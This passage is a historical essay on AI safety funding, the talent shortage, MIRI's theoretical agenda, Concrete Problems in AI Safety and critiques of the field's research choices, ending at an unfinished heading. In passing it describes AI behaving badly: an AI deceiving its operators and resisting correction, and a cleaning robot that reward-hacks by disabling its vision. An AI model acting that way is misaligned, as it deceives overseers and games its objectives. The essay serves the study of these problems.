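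Private investors put about $5 billion into AI start-ups in 2016, more than 700 times what the AI safety community spent. That total includes companies that merely applied AI to advertising or health care, but it excludes research inside large firms such as Google. The year's 658 deals averaged about $7.6 million each, more than the whole AI safety field spent.

The money looks less meagre per person. If about 50 people worked in the field in 2016, the $6.56 million came to roughly $130,000 each, including overheads. Donors also had more money available. By one estimate, effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI risk in 2019, a tenth of their giving across all causes, compared with $185 million on global health and $55 million on farm animals. Open Philanthropy could have afforded to give much more to AI safety if it had thought the opportunities good enough and its few grantmakers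 had had time to find and assess them. The small budgets of those years are therefore weak evidence that the field lacked access to money.

By 2023, critics thought the field was rich. Timnit Gebru and others who worked on the present harms of AI objected that a few technology billionaires were paying for research on speculative dangers, while people already hurt by existing systems received far less help. The $330 million from Open Philanthropy partly supports this argument. It came from one foundation, and it excludes money from Tallinn and FTX, the large cryptocurrency gift to FLI, and spending on the companies' own safety teams. Those teams, at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture, probably cost about $32 million a year in total, with a plausible range of $19 million to $54 million.

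There seems to be no published total for AI ethics funding to compare with the safety figures. The available figures are scattered and do not all support the critics. In January 2017 the MIT Media Lab announced a $27 million fund for the ethics and governance of AI, which it shared with Harvard. That was more than twice what AI Impacts expected the entire safety field to spend that year, although the fund would pay it out over several years.

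Ethics research is also harder to identify in a budget. In 2022 the British government's research funding agency announced £117 million for doctoral training in AI, with "responsible and trustworthy AI" as only one of several priorities. Even philanthropists did not always separate safety from ethics. *As Concern Grows, Another Philanthropy-Backed AI Watchdog Launches*, a January 2017 article, listed FLI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI among public-interest projects on AI in general, so anyone adding up such lists would count some safety money as ethics money.

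By 2023 AI safety non-profits probably had more philanthropic money than those concerned with discrimination and other present harms, because nobody has identified an ethics donor on the scale of Open Philanthropy. It is much less clear whether the safety field was richer once universities, governments and company ethics teams are included. Money was also an unreliable guide to influence. Campos and Schiff note that AI ethics was unusually successful for such a young field at winning policymakers' attention, and that government strategies on AI very often devoted large sections to its concerns.

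Both fields had far less money than the companies they hoped to influence. In 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, 30 times what Open Philanthropy had given to all its AI grantees over eight years.

### Government money and the position in 2026

Governments began spending substantial sums in 2023. In April, Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models, and the taskforce became its AI Safety Institute. The US National Science Foundation offered $20 million over two years for research on safe learning systems, with $5 million of it coming from Open Philanthropy. Canada later budgeted C$50 million over five years for its own institute, and Australia A$29.9 million over four years.

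Governments appear to have made most of the large new commitments since 2024. The 2026 dataset's compiler goes further and concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, but his totals since the field began do not support such a strong claim. They give about $339 million from governments and $415 million from philanthropists, and for Open Philanthropy they count only the grants he could list individually. Using the foundation's yearly totals instead raises the philanthropic total to about $540 million. The government figures also include entire programme budgets that will take years to spend, which distorts the series in the same way as the OpenAI grant.

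This has made the field less dependent on one foundation, though some groups have benefited less than others. Much of the public money pays for government institutes and their own staff, so a small non-profit can't easily use it to replace a lost grant. Investors have also put about $268 million into start-ups that sell AI security or tools for understanding how models work. They expect a return, so this money is unlikely to support research that nobody will buy.

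Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is still a major donor. In 2025 it invited proposals for $40 million of technical safety research. It directed more than $1 billion to all its causes that year, but has not published a total for AI. Tallinn's fund gave $34.9 million across its causes in 2025 and plans to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026.

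## Was money or people the scarcer resource?

The AI safety community was mainly short of money until about 2015. From 2016 to 2021 it had more trouble finding experienced researchers, managers and grantmakers. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, many applicants were short of money again. These dates are approximate because organisations faced different shortages at the same time. The middle period is the most disputed, since organisations said they badly needed people while turning away most of those who applied.

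### Why more money may not buy more research

The binding limit on a field is the scarce input that holds back its research. Adding more of the other inputs would not produce more research.

Take an invented field with ten senior researchers, each of whom can supervise three juniors. A senior researcher costs $200,000 a year and a junior $100,000, so a team of four costs $500,000. The number of working teams is

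teams = the smaller of (budget ÷ $500,000) and (number of supervisors)

A donor with $4 million can pay for eight teams, and a further $500,000 adds a ninth, so money is the limit at this stage. At $5 million, all ten supervisors have full teams, and the field needs more supervisors to grow further. A donor with $10 million can't double the field, because there is nobody to lead another ten teams. She could spend the second $5 million on 50 unsupervised juniors, but nobody would steer them away from hopeless problems or catch their mistakes.

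A shortage of grantmakers works the same way. If the donor's only grantmaker can assess six teams a year, the donor will fund six, even with enough money and supervisors for ten.

Money can loosen both limits over time. The donor can pay for training until some of the juniors are ready to supervise, or offer salaries that attract experienced people from other fields. But this can take years, and experienced people have to do the training.

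### From too little money to too little staff time

The response to FLI's 2015 competition for grants funded by Elon Musk is the best sign that money had been scarce until then. The competition drew about eight applicants for every award, and several of the winners were established computer scientists who did not need to be trained by the field.

Lack of belief in the field also kept it short of money. In 2011, for example, Karnofsky declined to recommend a grant to MIRI. Some of the money existed before 2015, but the people who controlled it were not yet convinced.

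By 2016 Open Philanthropy was convinced that AI risk deserved funding, but it was short of staff time to spend the money well. That year Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the foundation would place a larger bet on AI risk than on its other causes. The bet would be mainly senior staff time, which he called "a scarcer resource for us" than funding. He saw few "shovel-ready" grants, meaning ones his staff could investigate and recommend fairly quickly. Normally this would have counted against a cause, because the foundation already had more money than staff to assess grants. He went ahead because he thought the stakes were high enough and a year of senior staff time would put the foundation in a much better position to find good grants later.

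The work he described was slow and cheap. In about two months, his staff asked 35 AI researchers to talk, and spoke to 25. They also asked technical advisers which research problems were most important, and looked for past cases of donors helping a technical field grow.

Karnofsky was describing one foundation, and he also thought some existing AI safety organisations had substantial room for more funding. But Open Philanthropy was becoming the field's largest donor, so its shortage of staff time affected almost everyone who hoped for a grant. That shortage may also help explain why so much of its early money went out in a few very large awards, since a $30 million grant does not take a hundred times as long to assess as a $300,000 one.

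Smaller funds had similar trouble. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supported the wider movement, said it could not interview more applicants for its small grants programme mainly because it lacked staff time, not money. In 2021 a manager of the EA Infrastructure Fund, which paid for community-building projects, wrote that the fund had a lot of money but was short of promising applications.

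### What employers would give up to keep a colleague

The most widely discussed evidence comes from surveys of effective altruist organisations. In 80,000 Hours' *What skills are effective altruist organisations missing* (2017), organisations said how large a donation would have just made up for not hiring their most recent recruit. The 12 answers had a median of $307,000 and an average of $505,000.

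Two larger surveys followed, conducted mostly at annual meetings of the movement's leaders in Oakland, California. In 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), 24 of the 38 participants estimated how much money would make up for a typical recent senior hire having been unavailable, to them or anyone else, for another three years, and 23 did the same for a junior hire. In 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), 27 of the 37 participants valued a senior hire and 26 a junior one, but they answered a slightly different question, about the person having to stop work for three years. Participants in both years also rated, from 0 to 4, how much a lack of talent and a lack of funding each held their organisations back.

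| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Median value of a senior hire over three years | $1 million | $3 million |
| Median value of a junior hire over three years | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Average rating for lack of talent | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Average rating for lack of funding | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The 2018 medians come to $1 million a year for a senior colleague and $150,000 a year for a junior one. The new wording may explain part of the rise, since losing a trained colleague is worse than waiting longer for a new one. Answers also varied widely. A third of those who put a figure on a senior hire in 2018 wanted at least $10 million, while the lowest tenth would have accepted $380,000 or less.

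Other questions pointed the same way. In 2017 the median respondent thought that doubling the organisation's funding would let it do 28% more good, and that doubling its pool of applicants, adjusted for quality, would let it do 40% more. In 2018 the median respondent would have exchanged one good hire for two equally good ones who arrived two years later. That implies a discount rate of

2^(1/2) − 1 ≈ 41% a year

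against a median of 16% for donations. Respondents were apparently much more impatient for people than for money, though some may have seen little use for a second person with the same skills.

The question closest to AI safety was how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add someone to the community who could get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI. The median answer from 18 respondents was $2.5 million.

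All these numbers are weak evidence about the AI safety community in particular. Only eight of the 37 respondents in 2018 came from groups that worked on AI risk, such as MIRI, FHI and OpenAI, and four more came from Open Philanthropy. Others worked on animal welfare or global poverty. Many respondents answered quickly, and some may have remembered the previous year's results. 80,000 Hours had little confidence in the dollar figures and advised readers not to change their plans much because of them. An organisation with no good use for extra donations would give up a large sum to keep almost anyone, so a high figure may reflect a surplus of money as much as a shortage of people.

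The ratings are more persuasive because they do not depend on a hypothetical sale. In 2019 the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours invited 56 people to take a similar survey, and the 33 who replied gave ratings much like those from the year before. Respondents could also describe other limits on their organisations, and 11 of the 17 published comments mentioned managing, mentoring or training people. One organisation said it could hire more researchers if it could supervise them better.

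When 80,000 Hours asked in 2017 whether higher pay would help with hiring, one manager guessed that raising salaries by 50% would increase hiring by only about 10%, while total costs would rise by about 30% because existing staff would need the same increase. Another said that qualified people "just don't really exist". A third said that the organisation faced institutional limits on pay. One respondent doubted that there was a lack of candidates, and thought the difficulty was building trust in them and training them.

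### The applicants they turned away

Open Philanthropy's own recruitment supports that last view. In February 2018 it advertised for research analysts to investigate questions across all its causes. Muehlhauser reported in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* that more than a hundred applicants had very strong résumés and seemed committed to the foundation's mission. After three written tests and an interview, the foundation invited 17 people to a three-month paid trial. Twelve took part, and the foundation hired four of them, as well as a fifth person who had not done a trial.

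Muehlhauser concluded that the supply of talent was strong, but that the foundation's ability to "assess and deploy" it was weak. Much of the work was new, so he had no finished examples to show the candidates. The foundation usually could not tell who would suit the job until about two months into the trial. He thought several of the rejected candidates could have done excellent work there. He also thought better training materials could take years to complete.

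These jobs were not in technical AI safety, and almost all the trial candidates spent part of their time evaluating farm animal welfare grants. But the foundation that paid for much of the AI safety field could not quickly absorb even a tenth of its strong applicants.

Jobs could still be hard to get. In *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, a pseudonymous job-seeker described applying for 20 positions in 12 months without receiving an offer. The jobs involved the long-term future, building the EA movement, or support work such as grantmaking. One person's experience can't show how common this was, but the post prompted wide discussion in early 2019.

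In March 2019 an anonymous founder argued in *EA is vetting-constrained* that the movement had billions of dollars and plenty of talented people without jobs, but that grantmakers lacked the time to assess the young organisations that could bring the two together. The founder estimated that there were at least 10 to 20 such organisations. One of them had approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which kept postponing its decision and said it did not have the capacity to review the application properly. Another funder rejected a project because it lacked the expertise to judge it, and explained that it relied heavily on references in such cases.

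Grantmakers who replied to the post only partly agreed. A manager of a movement-building fund had received fewer applications than expected and had time to assess more. The fund had supported about a quarter of the applications, and about half were clearly too weak. A grantmaker with experience at Open Philanthropy said that the easy grants had already been made, and that the remaining projects needed more help with their plans or teams. A third commenter thought the scarcest resource was the time of senior experts, whom grantmakers had to consult about complicated proposals. If so, hiring more junior grantmakers would have helped less than the founder hoped.

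### How organisations could need people and reject them

The surveys and the rejections are compatible because the surveys asked about colleagues whom an organisation had already found, trained and learned to trust. Most applicants had none of these advantages. In the invented field, losing one supervisor would leave three juniors without guidance, so an employer would give up a great deal to keep her. The same employer might reject a talented thirty-first junior because all ten supervisors already had three juniors each.

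Growth was slow. By 80,000 Hours' rough count, the surveyed organisations together hired 30 to 50 people in about a year, or around two each. Most were small enough that one bad hire could do serious damage, and managers who spent months recruiting had less time for research or grants.

The phrase "talent-constrained" hid this distinction. The job-seeker in *After one year of applying for EA jobs* had taken it as an appeal for people, then concluded after 20 rejections that only capable people were wanted. Had they known how competitive the jobs were, they would have applied for fewer and looked for other careers sooner. 80,000 Hours acknowledged in April 2019 that its use of the term had caused confusion, and said it was more useful to name the particular skills each problem required.

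### Did the community create its own shortage?

The shortage of trusted people depended partly on whom the community was willing to trust. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson have criticised AI safety as an intellectual monoculture. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and co-authors, describes a community whose recruitment and research reinforced each other. On this view, experienced people were available in universities, government and industry, but jobs and grants went mostly to people already in the same social network.

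Open Philanthropy's recruitment provides some data on this criticism. Of the 58 applicants who did best on its tests, 90% had heard of the job through several sources in the foundation's existing networks, and none came through its outreach to strangers. But Muehlhauser admitted that one of the tests may have given too much credit to people who already knew certain ideas, so the results can't show whether outsiders were less suitable or had just read different things.

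Employers had reason to prefer insiders, because supervisors were scarce and a new colleague who shared an organisation's unusual goals needed less supervision. Hiring them made each appointment easier but did little to bring in senior people from elsewhere, who might have eased the shortage. In 2016 Karnofsky worried that his closest advisers and the effective altruism community might be an "echo chamber" that reinforced his views.

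The usual reply to the critics is that few mainstream researchers wanted to join. Karnofsky hoped that leading figures in machine learning would take charge of the technical work, but saw little in their field's culture or institutions that would encourage them to. The 25 researchers his staff interviewed were less hostile than he had expected, though a few prominent likely sceptics declined to talk. Most of those interviewed had spent little time on the subject. The computer science professor who avoided AI safety had a stronger reason, because he feared losing his funding.

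Many strong academics applied to the FLI competition, which suggests that money could change those incentives. But most of the grants were only large enough to pay for part of a researcher's time, and professors who won them did not have to train new safety researchers. The closed network probably made the shortage worse, but opening it would not have quickly produced many full-time supervisors.

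### After FTX

The collapse of FTX made money the immediate obstacle for many applicants, just as many more people wanted to join the field. Grantmakers' time was still scarce too. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supported many individuals, was short of staff in 2023, partly because its managers did not stay long. An applicant who waited months for an answer might have been waiting for money, for someone to assess the application, or for both.

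By 2026 the field was training far more junior researchers. According to the April 2026 review of the field's hiring needs, many research fellowships still accepted fewer than 3% of applicants, and there were too few senior researchers to supervise fellowship graduates. Hiring managers told MATS, a prominent fellowship programme, that they therefore looked for recruits who could work with little supervision. Recent advances in AI were also making junior researchers less useful to employers.

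Supervision still seems to be an important limit on technical research, though not an absolute one. MATS reports that 80% of its participants from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, though the figure may be lower elsewhere because MATS is unusually prestigious. Some of the missing supervisors may also be easier to find than the term "senior researcher" implies, because a good research manager doesn't have to be an outstanding researcher.

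People who can assess grants also remain scarce. The review cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide work on AI safety, although they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Some foundations are growing quickly. Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled. The reviewer had been in the field for only four months and relied heavily on material from MATS and Coefficient Giving, so the evidence is better for research and grantmaking than for policy, where very little information is public.

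### How a shortage can influence the choice of problems

Shortages can affect what researchers study as well as how many of them there are. Cost influences that choice most directly, because a theorist needs little beyond a salary, while an experimenter may also need engineers and expensive computers. If cost keeps researchers from running experiments, a large grant should change their work fairly soon.

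A donor could offer money for work in machine learning or in government and policy and still find few effective altruists able to do it. In a 2018 survey, 19 respondents said the movement needed more expertise in machine learning, and 23 said it needed more experts in government and policy. Philosophers, by contrast, were so plentiful in the community that they came at or near the bottom of the list of needed skills in both 2017 and 2018.

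Supervisors pass on their interests and methods. A student taught by a mathematician is more likely to take up a mathematical problem, and may later teach the same approach to others. When there are only ten supervisors, their specialities can shape the work of 30 juniors, even if some of those juniors would have preferred another subject.

Finally, a small group of funders can favour the projects they understand or the applicants they know, even without telling anyone what to study. A funder that relies on references when it lacks expertise will tend to choose people its contacts can vouch for, and researchers who need a grant have reason to propose work those contacts will recognise as useful.

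## Why was so much of the early technical work theoretical?

Early technical safety research was mostly theoretical because the people who did most of it thought that experiments on the AI of the day would teach them little about superhuman machines. A lack of money and engineers also pushed them towards mathematics. But MIRI, the largest technical group, kept working on the same kind of question after its income grew severalfold, which suggests that its beliefs influenced its choice of research more than its budget did.

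### What the early researchers did

Researchers at FHI were still trying to establish what the problems were, so they did not need a working system to study. They asked broad questions about what a machine more intelligent than people might do and how people could control it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom brought together many arguments on these questions, including why an AI with almost any goal might deceive its operators, whether they could restrict its actions, and how it might learn what people value. A 2012 paper by Bostrom and two colleagues examined an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions.

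MIRI turned to mathematics fairly late. From about 2006 to 2012, it mainly tried to build communities concerned with existential risk and good reasoning. It made agent foundations its focus in 2013 and released its first technical agenda, by its researchers Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, at the end of 2014.

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) described three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying goals that are actually good, and making sure the agent cooperates when its designers correct their mistakes. Four of the agenda's six topics concerned reliability, because it had the most questions researchers could already work on.

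One of the four topics was decision theory. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The two copies are bound to make the same choice, yet an agent using standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and chooses betrayal. Another topic was logical uncertainty. A person can know every part of a complicated machine and still be unsure where a ball dropped into it will come out. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this doubt, because it assumes that anyone who knows the machine's design also knows everything that follows from it.

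### How can an agent trust its successor?

An AI that designs a more intelligent successor can't check it by working out in advance everything it will do, because then the successor would not be more intelligent. The AI needs a more general argument that its own reasoning is sound and the successor reasons the same way, so the successor's reasoning is sound too. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to know how an agent could reach this conclusion without contradicting itself.

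They started with agents that rely on mathematical proof, which engineers already use to check critical software such as autopilots. Call the agent's axioms and rules of inference T. The agent acts only when it can prove in T that the action is safe, and its successor follows the same rule. To approve the successor, the agent needs to prove in T, for any action b that the successor might take:

if T proves "b is safe", then b is safe

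This looks harmless, since it only means that T's proofs about safety can be trusted. But in 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that, for any statement S:

if T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T proves S

The agent can therefore trust its successor's proof about b only if it can already prove for itself that b is safe, so it would still have to check every action. It also can't adopt a general rule that whatever T proves is true. The rule would cover false statements such as 0 = 1, so by Löb's theorem T would prove 0 = 1. A system that proves a contradiction can prove anything, including that every action is safe.

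MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle. One way round it is to give the successor a weaker set of axioms, which T can prove to be sound. But the successor must then give its own successor a weaker set still. An agent that starts with ten levels of axioms above the weakest set can have only ten generations of successors, each able to prove less than the one before, whereas a self-improving machine needs successors that can prove at least as much as it can.

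By 2014 researchers had found partial solutions in simplified models. They had also begun to study agents that reason with probabilities, where many of the same difficulties reappeared. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, Soares wrote that he had found a solution to the original version of the problem but had not yet published it. Even a full solution for agents that use proofs would leave a large gap, because a practical AI would have to judge its successor without certainty. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged this and treated formal logic as a starting point.

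MIRI had more success with logical uncertainty. In 2016 its researchers published logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. MIRI acknowledged that machine learning researchers had no practical use for it. MIRI developed it to make researchers less confused about what good reasoning is, so that they could later describe the alignment problem precisely.

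### The explanation from shortage

Mathematics suited MIRI's small budget. On less than $1 million a year, the institute could pay several theorists but could not have matched company salaries for a team of engineers.

Theoretical work also suited the staff. Yudkowsky was a theorist, and many of his colleagues had a background in physics or were programmers interested in formal logic. Before MIRI took up its new research directions, the only way it knew to speed up its work was to hire "a (relatively atypical) breed of mathematician". An ordinary software engineer would have had little to do there, even if a donor had paid her salary.

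Researchers also had no AI that behaved in the way they feared. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at Go in 2016, could only play Go, so nobody could use it to study how a machine might deceive its operators. Soares and Fallenstein thought it would be difficult, if not impossible, to begin most of the practical work on aligning superhuman systems before anyone had a working design for one. More money would not have removed this obstacle, because no such system existed in 2014 for a donor to buy.

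Smaller experiments were possible, though, and the agenda itself describes one. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The algorithm instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. Graduate students could have looked for similar shortcuts in cheap simulations. A lack of money therefore better explains why MIRI ran no large experiments than why it put so little effort into small ones.

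### The explanation from belief

Soares and Fallenstein used the makeshift radio to argue that testing was not enough. The algorithm would not have built the radio in a simulation that included only the features its designers thought relevant. A superhuman AI could likewise pass every test and then do something its makers had never imagined. Before anyone relied on such a system, Soares and Fallenstein wanted to understand why it would behave well.

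Soares and Fallenstein explained the role of theory with an example from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves and replies. No computer could search the entire tree, but the description gave programmers a standard to approximate with practical shortcuts. MIRI hoped to provide a similar foundation for general intelligence. Soares and Fallenstein knew that engineers often build things before anyone has a theory of how they work, but they thought this too dangerous when a mistake could be catastrophic.

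MIRI also required problems to be tractable, uncrowded, more useful for alignment than for AI in general, and unsafe to leave to future machines. It left out program verification (using proofs to check software), which it considered crucial, mainly because an active community was already working on it. By MIRI's own account, then, a shortage of other people working on the same problems influenced its agenda.

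MIRI disagreed with the rest of the field more about whether neural networks could be made safe than about whether they would work, and its writings do not suggest that it neglected them because it expected them to fail. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein thought that poorly understood methods might well produce superintelligence, but that people would then be unlikely to align it. A second MIRI agenda, by Taylor and colleagues (2016), covered eight research areas for advanced machine learning systems. Two years later many of the staff were "somewhat alarmed" by the speed of progress in machine learning, but MIRI still expected a general AI built on similar principles to be too opaque to align.

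A reader of *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a LessWrong post about the 2014 agenda, doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before the machines existed. He thought the theory and the machines would have to develop together, because in his experience even a primitive prototype helped a great deal in thinking about safety. If he was right, MIRI was attempting the hardest part of the work without the evidence that would have made it easier.

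### What MIRI did with more money

If MIRI did mathematics mainly because it lacked money, its research should have changed when it could afford something else. Its income rose quickly after 2016, which let it hire more researchers, though slowly. The 2017 fundraiser passed its third and final target (MIRI, 2017), and the institute planned to hire ten researchers over the next two years. A year later it had added only two. By the end of 2019 it had added eight, and a ninth was due to start in February, which would bring the research team to 20.

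The 2018 update described a real change in methods. MIRI now wanted engineers to build software that would test its researchers' intuitions, and it was less strict about finding people who shared its taste in research problems. It wrote that its finances were now good enough to add new approaches to its existing ones. Fallenstein had begun an early version of the work around 2015, and MIRI had told donors that it would explore alternative approaches if it had more money. This is the best evidence for the shortage explanation, since MIRI apparently had some of the ideas before it had the people and money to pursue them.

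MIRI's beliefs better explain what it chose to build. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly makes small adjustments to reduce a system's errors. MIRI wanted to find an alternative that was easier to understand and align from the start, rather than make existing systems more robust, which it did not expect to solve the main problem. Soares warned potential recruits that if the older theory did not excite them, they probably would not like the new work either. The extra money let MIRI run more experiments, but they were still about the questions it had been asking in 2014.

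The new programme did not last long. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the part he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He was unsure whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. MIRI kept most of this research private, so outsiders can't easily judge which it was.

He did not list lack of money among the causes. MIRI spent just over $7.4 million in 2020, more than four times its 2016 budget, and had enough support that it held no formal fundraiser that winter. After this failure, MIRI was still pessimistic about most other proposals in the field and did not expect its next projects to resemble the work popular elsewhere. If MIRI had done theory only because it was cheap, it would have had good reason to switch by then.

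In 2023 MIRI made a much larger change, making public communication and policy change its top priority, ahead of research, according to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). The leadership had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of the staff had expected. One colleague, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed. She thought research was still what MIRI did best, and MIRI published her argument that it should hire more people for empirical work. The leadership now saw time as the scarce resource. This judgement depended on how fast they thought AI would advance and how hard they thought alignment was, so it again supports the belief explanation.

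MIRI's history is an imperfect test, however, because for years MIRI had hired only people whose research taste was extremely close to its own. A group chosen this way will probably keep its beliefs when it gets more money. MIRI's early shortage of people with other backgrounds may have influenced its later beliefs, even though its budget no longer forced it to do mathematics.

### Safety problems for machine learning researchers

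In June 2016 a group of researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley took a different approach. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described safety as the prevention of accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of an AI system. They identified five problems and illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

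- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking:** its designers reward it for an office free of messes, so it disables its vision and no longer finds any.
- **Scalable oversight:** it has to distinguish rubbish from people's belongings, but can only occasionally ask them what is theirs.
- **Safe exploration:** it should experiment with ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
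- **Distributional shift:** it learns habits in an office that would be dangerous in a factory.

All five can be stated in the language of machine learning. To prevent side effects, for example, a designer could subtract a penalty from the robot's reward whenever it changes its surroundings:

reward = reward for the task − λ × d(current state, starting state)

Here d measures how different the two states are, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that this robot would resist all change, including changes other people made in the room. A better penalty would compare the current state with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing is not always safe, since a robot carrying a heavy box can't just stop moving. Researchers could begin to test such ideas with a simulated room and a few virtual vases.

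MIRI had worked on much the same problem in 2014, when Soares and Fallenstein asked how to give an AI an incentive to have a low impact, given that even its own memory is part of the physical world. Their version required a general definition of impact. *Concrete Problems* instead called for an algorithm that did better than the last one, a kind of task machine learning researchers already knew how to do.

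"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gave many more people a way to contribute, because they needed neither training in mathematical logic nor a belief in superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues thought that discussing extreme scenarios was unnecessary and could lead to vague speculation. A graduate student could work on reward hacking, publish the result at an ordinary machine learning conference and still get a job if she left safety research. Few machine learning researchers ever worked on safety, and nobody seems to have counted how many did so because of the paper, but they were a much larger group than MIRI could ever have recruited from.

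The larger pool had drawbacks, at least by MIRI's standards. Safe exploration and distributional shift already had a sizeable literature, so MIRI would probably have considered them too crowded. Much of the work would also make AI more useful in general. Amodei and colleagues saw this as an advantage, whereas Soares and Fallenstein wanted problems whose solutions would help mainly with alignment. Even the new approach was too abstract for some purposes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the five problems with real cases to look for difficulties that such technical definitions miss.

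Researchers' beliefs had changed along with the supply of workers. *What just happened?*, a critical history by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, describes *Concrete Problems* as an early step in a broader move towards practical work. The history attributes the main arguments for this move to Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*. He thought people might build general AI without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence, in which case safety researchers should learn to align the kind of system that already existed. The move began around the time OpenAI opened and Open Philanthropy became active in the field, so the effect of his arguments is hard to separate from that of the new jobs and grants.

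### Did researchers choose what was easy?

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), John Wentworth, a researcher who favours theory, argued that most of the field had gone wrong. He compared safety researchers to a drunk man who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there.

He illustrated this with two imaginary newcomers. Alice studies how to get an AI to reveal what it knows. After a few months she understands why the problem is so hard, realises that she is making no progress and leaves for policy work. Bob studies debate, in which AIs argue against each other in front of a human judge, and soon has some modest results. Funders can see these results but can't easily measure whether his work makes humanity safer, so Bob keeps his funding and stays in the field. If enough newcomers have similar experiences, most of the field will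 end up working on easy problems without anyone having planned it.

Wentworth thought companies selected ideas in a similar way, because a chief executive who wants to build general AI quickly will prefer a theory of safety that permits it. He also thought many newcomers turned away from the hardest problems because they couldn't see where to start. He blamed this on recruitment through effective altruist student clubs, and wanted the field to recruit people with roughly the technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist. In his view, even a well-funded field can neglect important problems, because its funders reward the progress they can measure.

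Wentworth took it as a premise that most current work misses the hard problems, and referred readers to earlier posts for the argument. In one of them, Soares argued that current proposals neglected the danger that an AI could suddenly become much more capable and lose the safe behaviour it had shown before. Anyone who rejects Wentworth's premise has much less reason to think the field has gone wrong. Wentworth noted that his selection model would work the same way if the easy problems were the right ones.

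One later reviewer thought that much of what Wentworth called searching under the streetlight was researchers sensibly prioritising tractable problems. The same reviewer said that Wentworth had misdescribed the technical background of MATS fellows, and that most work in any field is poor. Another reviewer found Wentworth's account of recruitment insightful, but thought researchers could also do excellent work by following their curiosity.

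One researcher compared the dispute to the history of language models. Many experts had dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching, but scaling them up led to major progress. He thought interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models, could prove just as valuable. Wentworth partly agreed. He thought interpretability might plausibly solve the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have.

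Other replies concerned the weaknesses of theory. Theorists get little feedback from practice, so they can spend years on elegant mathematics that turns out to be useless. Funders also struggle to choose between researchers who may have nothing to show for years. One theorist thought that MIRI's admission of failure had convinced many people that all such work was hopeless. This would explain part of the move away from theory even if researchers had no preference for easy problems.

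The early theorists also looked for problems they could make progress on. Soares and Fallenstein used four tests, the first of which was tractability. They called the problem of teaching an AI what to value "vital", but gave it much less space than the design of reliable agents, which offered more questions they could start on. Their results were harder to display than Bob's, and Open Philanthropy could not easily judge their quality. In its early years, MIRI relied on other donors who already shared its view of the problem. Despite the difficulty of judging the work, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020, more than all its other donors combined.

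## Why did experimental safety research move into AI companies?

Experimental safety research moved into AI companies because the companies had the most capable models and could pay the engineers who knew how to train them. In 2017 a university laboratory could have afforded the computing power for one of the field's most influential experiments, but a few years later only a handful of companies could train the largest language models. The researchers who moved also agreed with Christiano that experiments on existing neural networks were worth doing, a view that MIRI's theorists mostly rejected.

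### What an experiment needed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. Open Philanthropy's grants for work on AI risk totaled less than that in 2021, the year it gave the most before the public turn.

Safety researchers rarely have to train such a model from scratch. They can adjust a finished one for far less money, but only if its owner lets them. In 2020, OpenAI began letting outside users send text to GPT-3 and read its replies, which was enough to test how the model behaved. To look for the causes of that behaviour, researchers also needed the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, which OpenAI did not release.

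Experimental safety research also needed people who could train large models. This meant keeping many processors working together for weeks, and few people in the AI safety community had ever done it. Those who could were expensive. AI Impacts assumed, very roughly, $300,000 a year for a company safety researcher, but the best-known scientists earned much more. In 2016, when OpenAI was still a non-profit, it paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million, which was more than MIRI's whole budget for the year.

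Campos and Schiff describe a "massive inequality of resources" by 2023, when only the largest companies could provide the data, infrastructure and wages needed to develop leading models. In 2016 the gap in pay was already wide, but the gap in compute was much narrower.

### The moves of 2016

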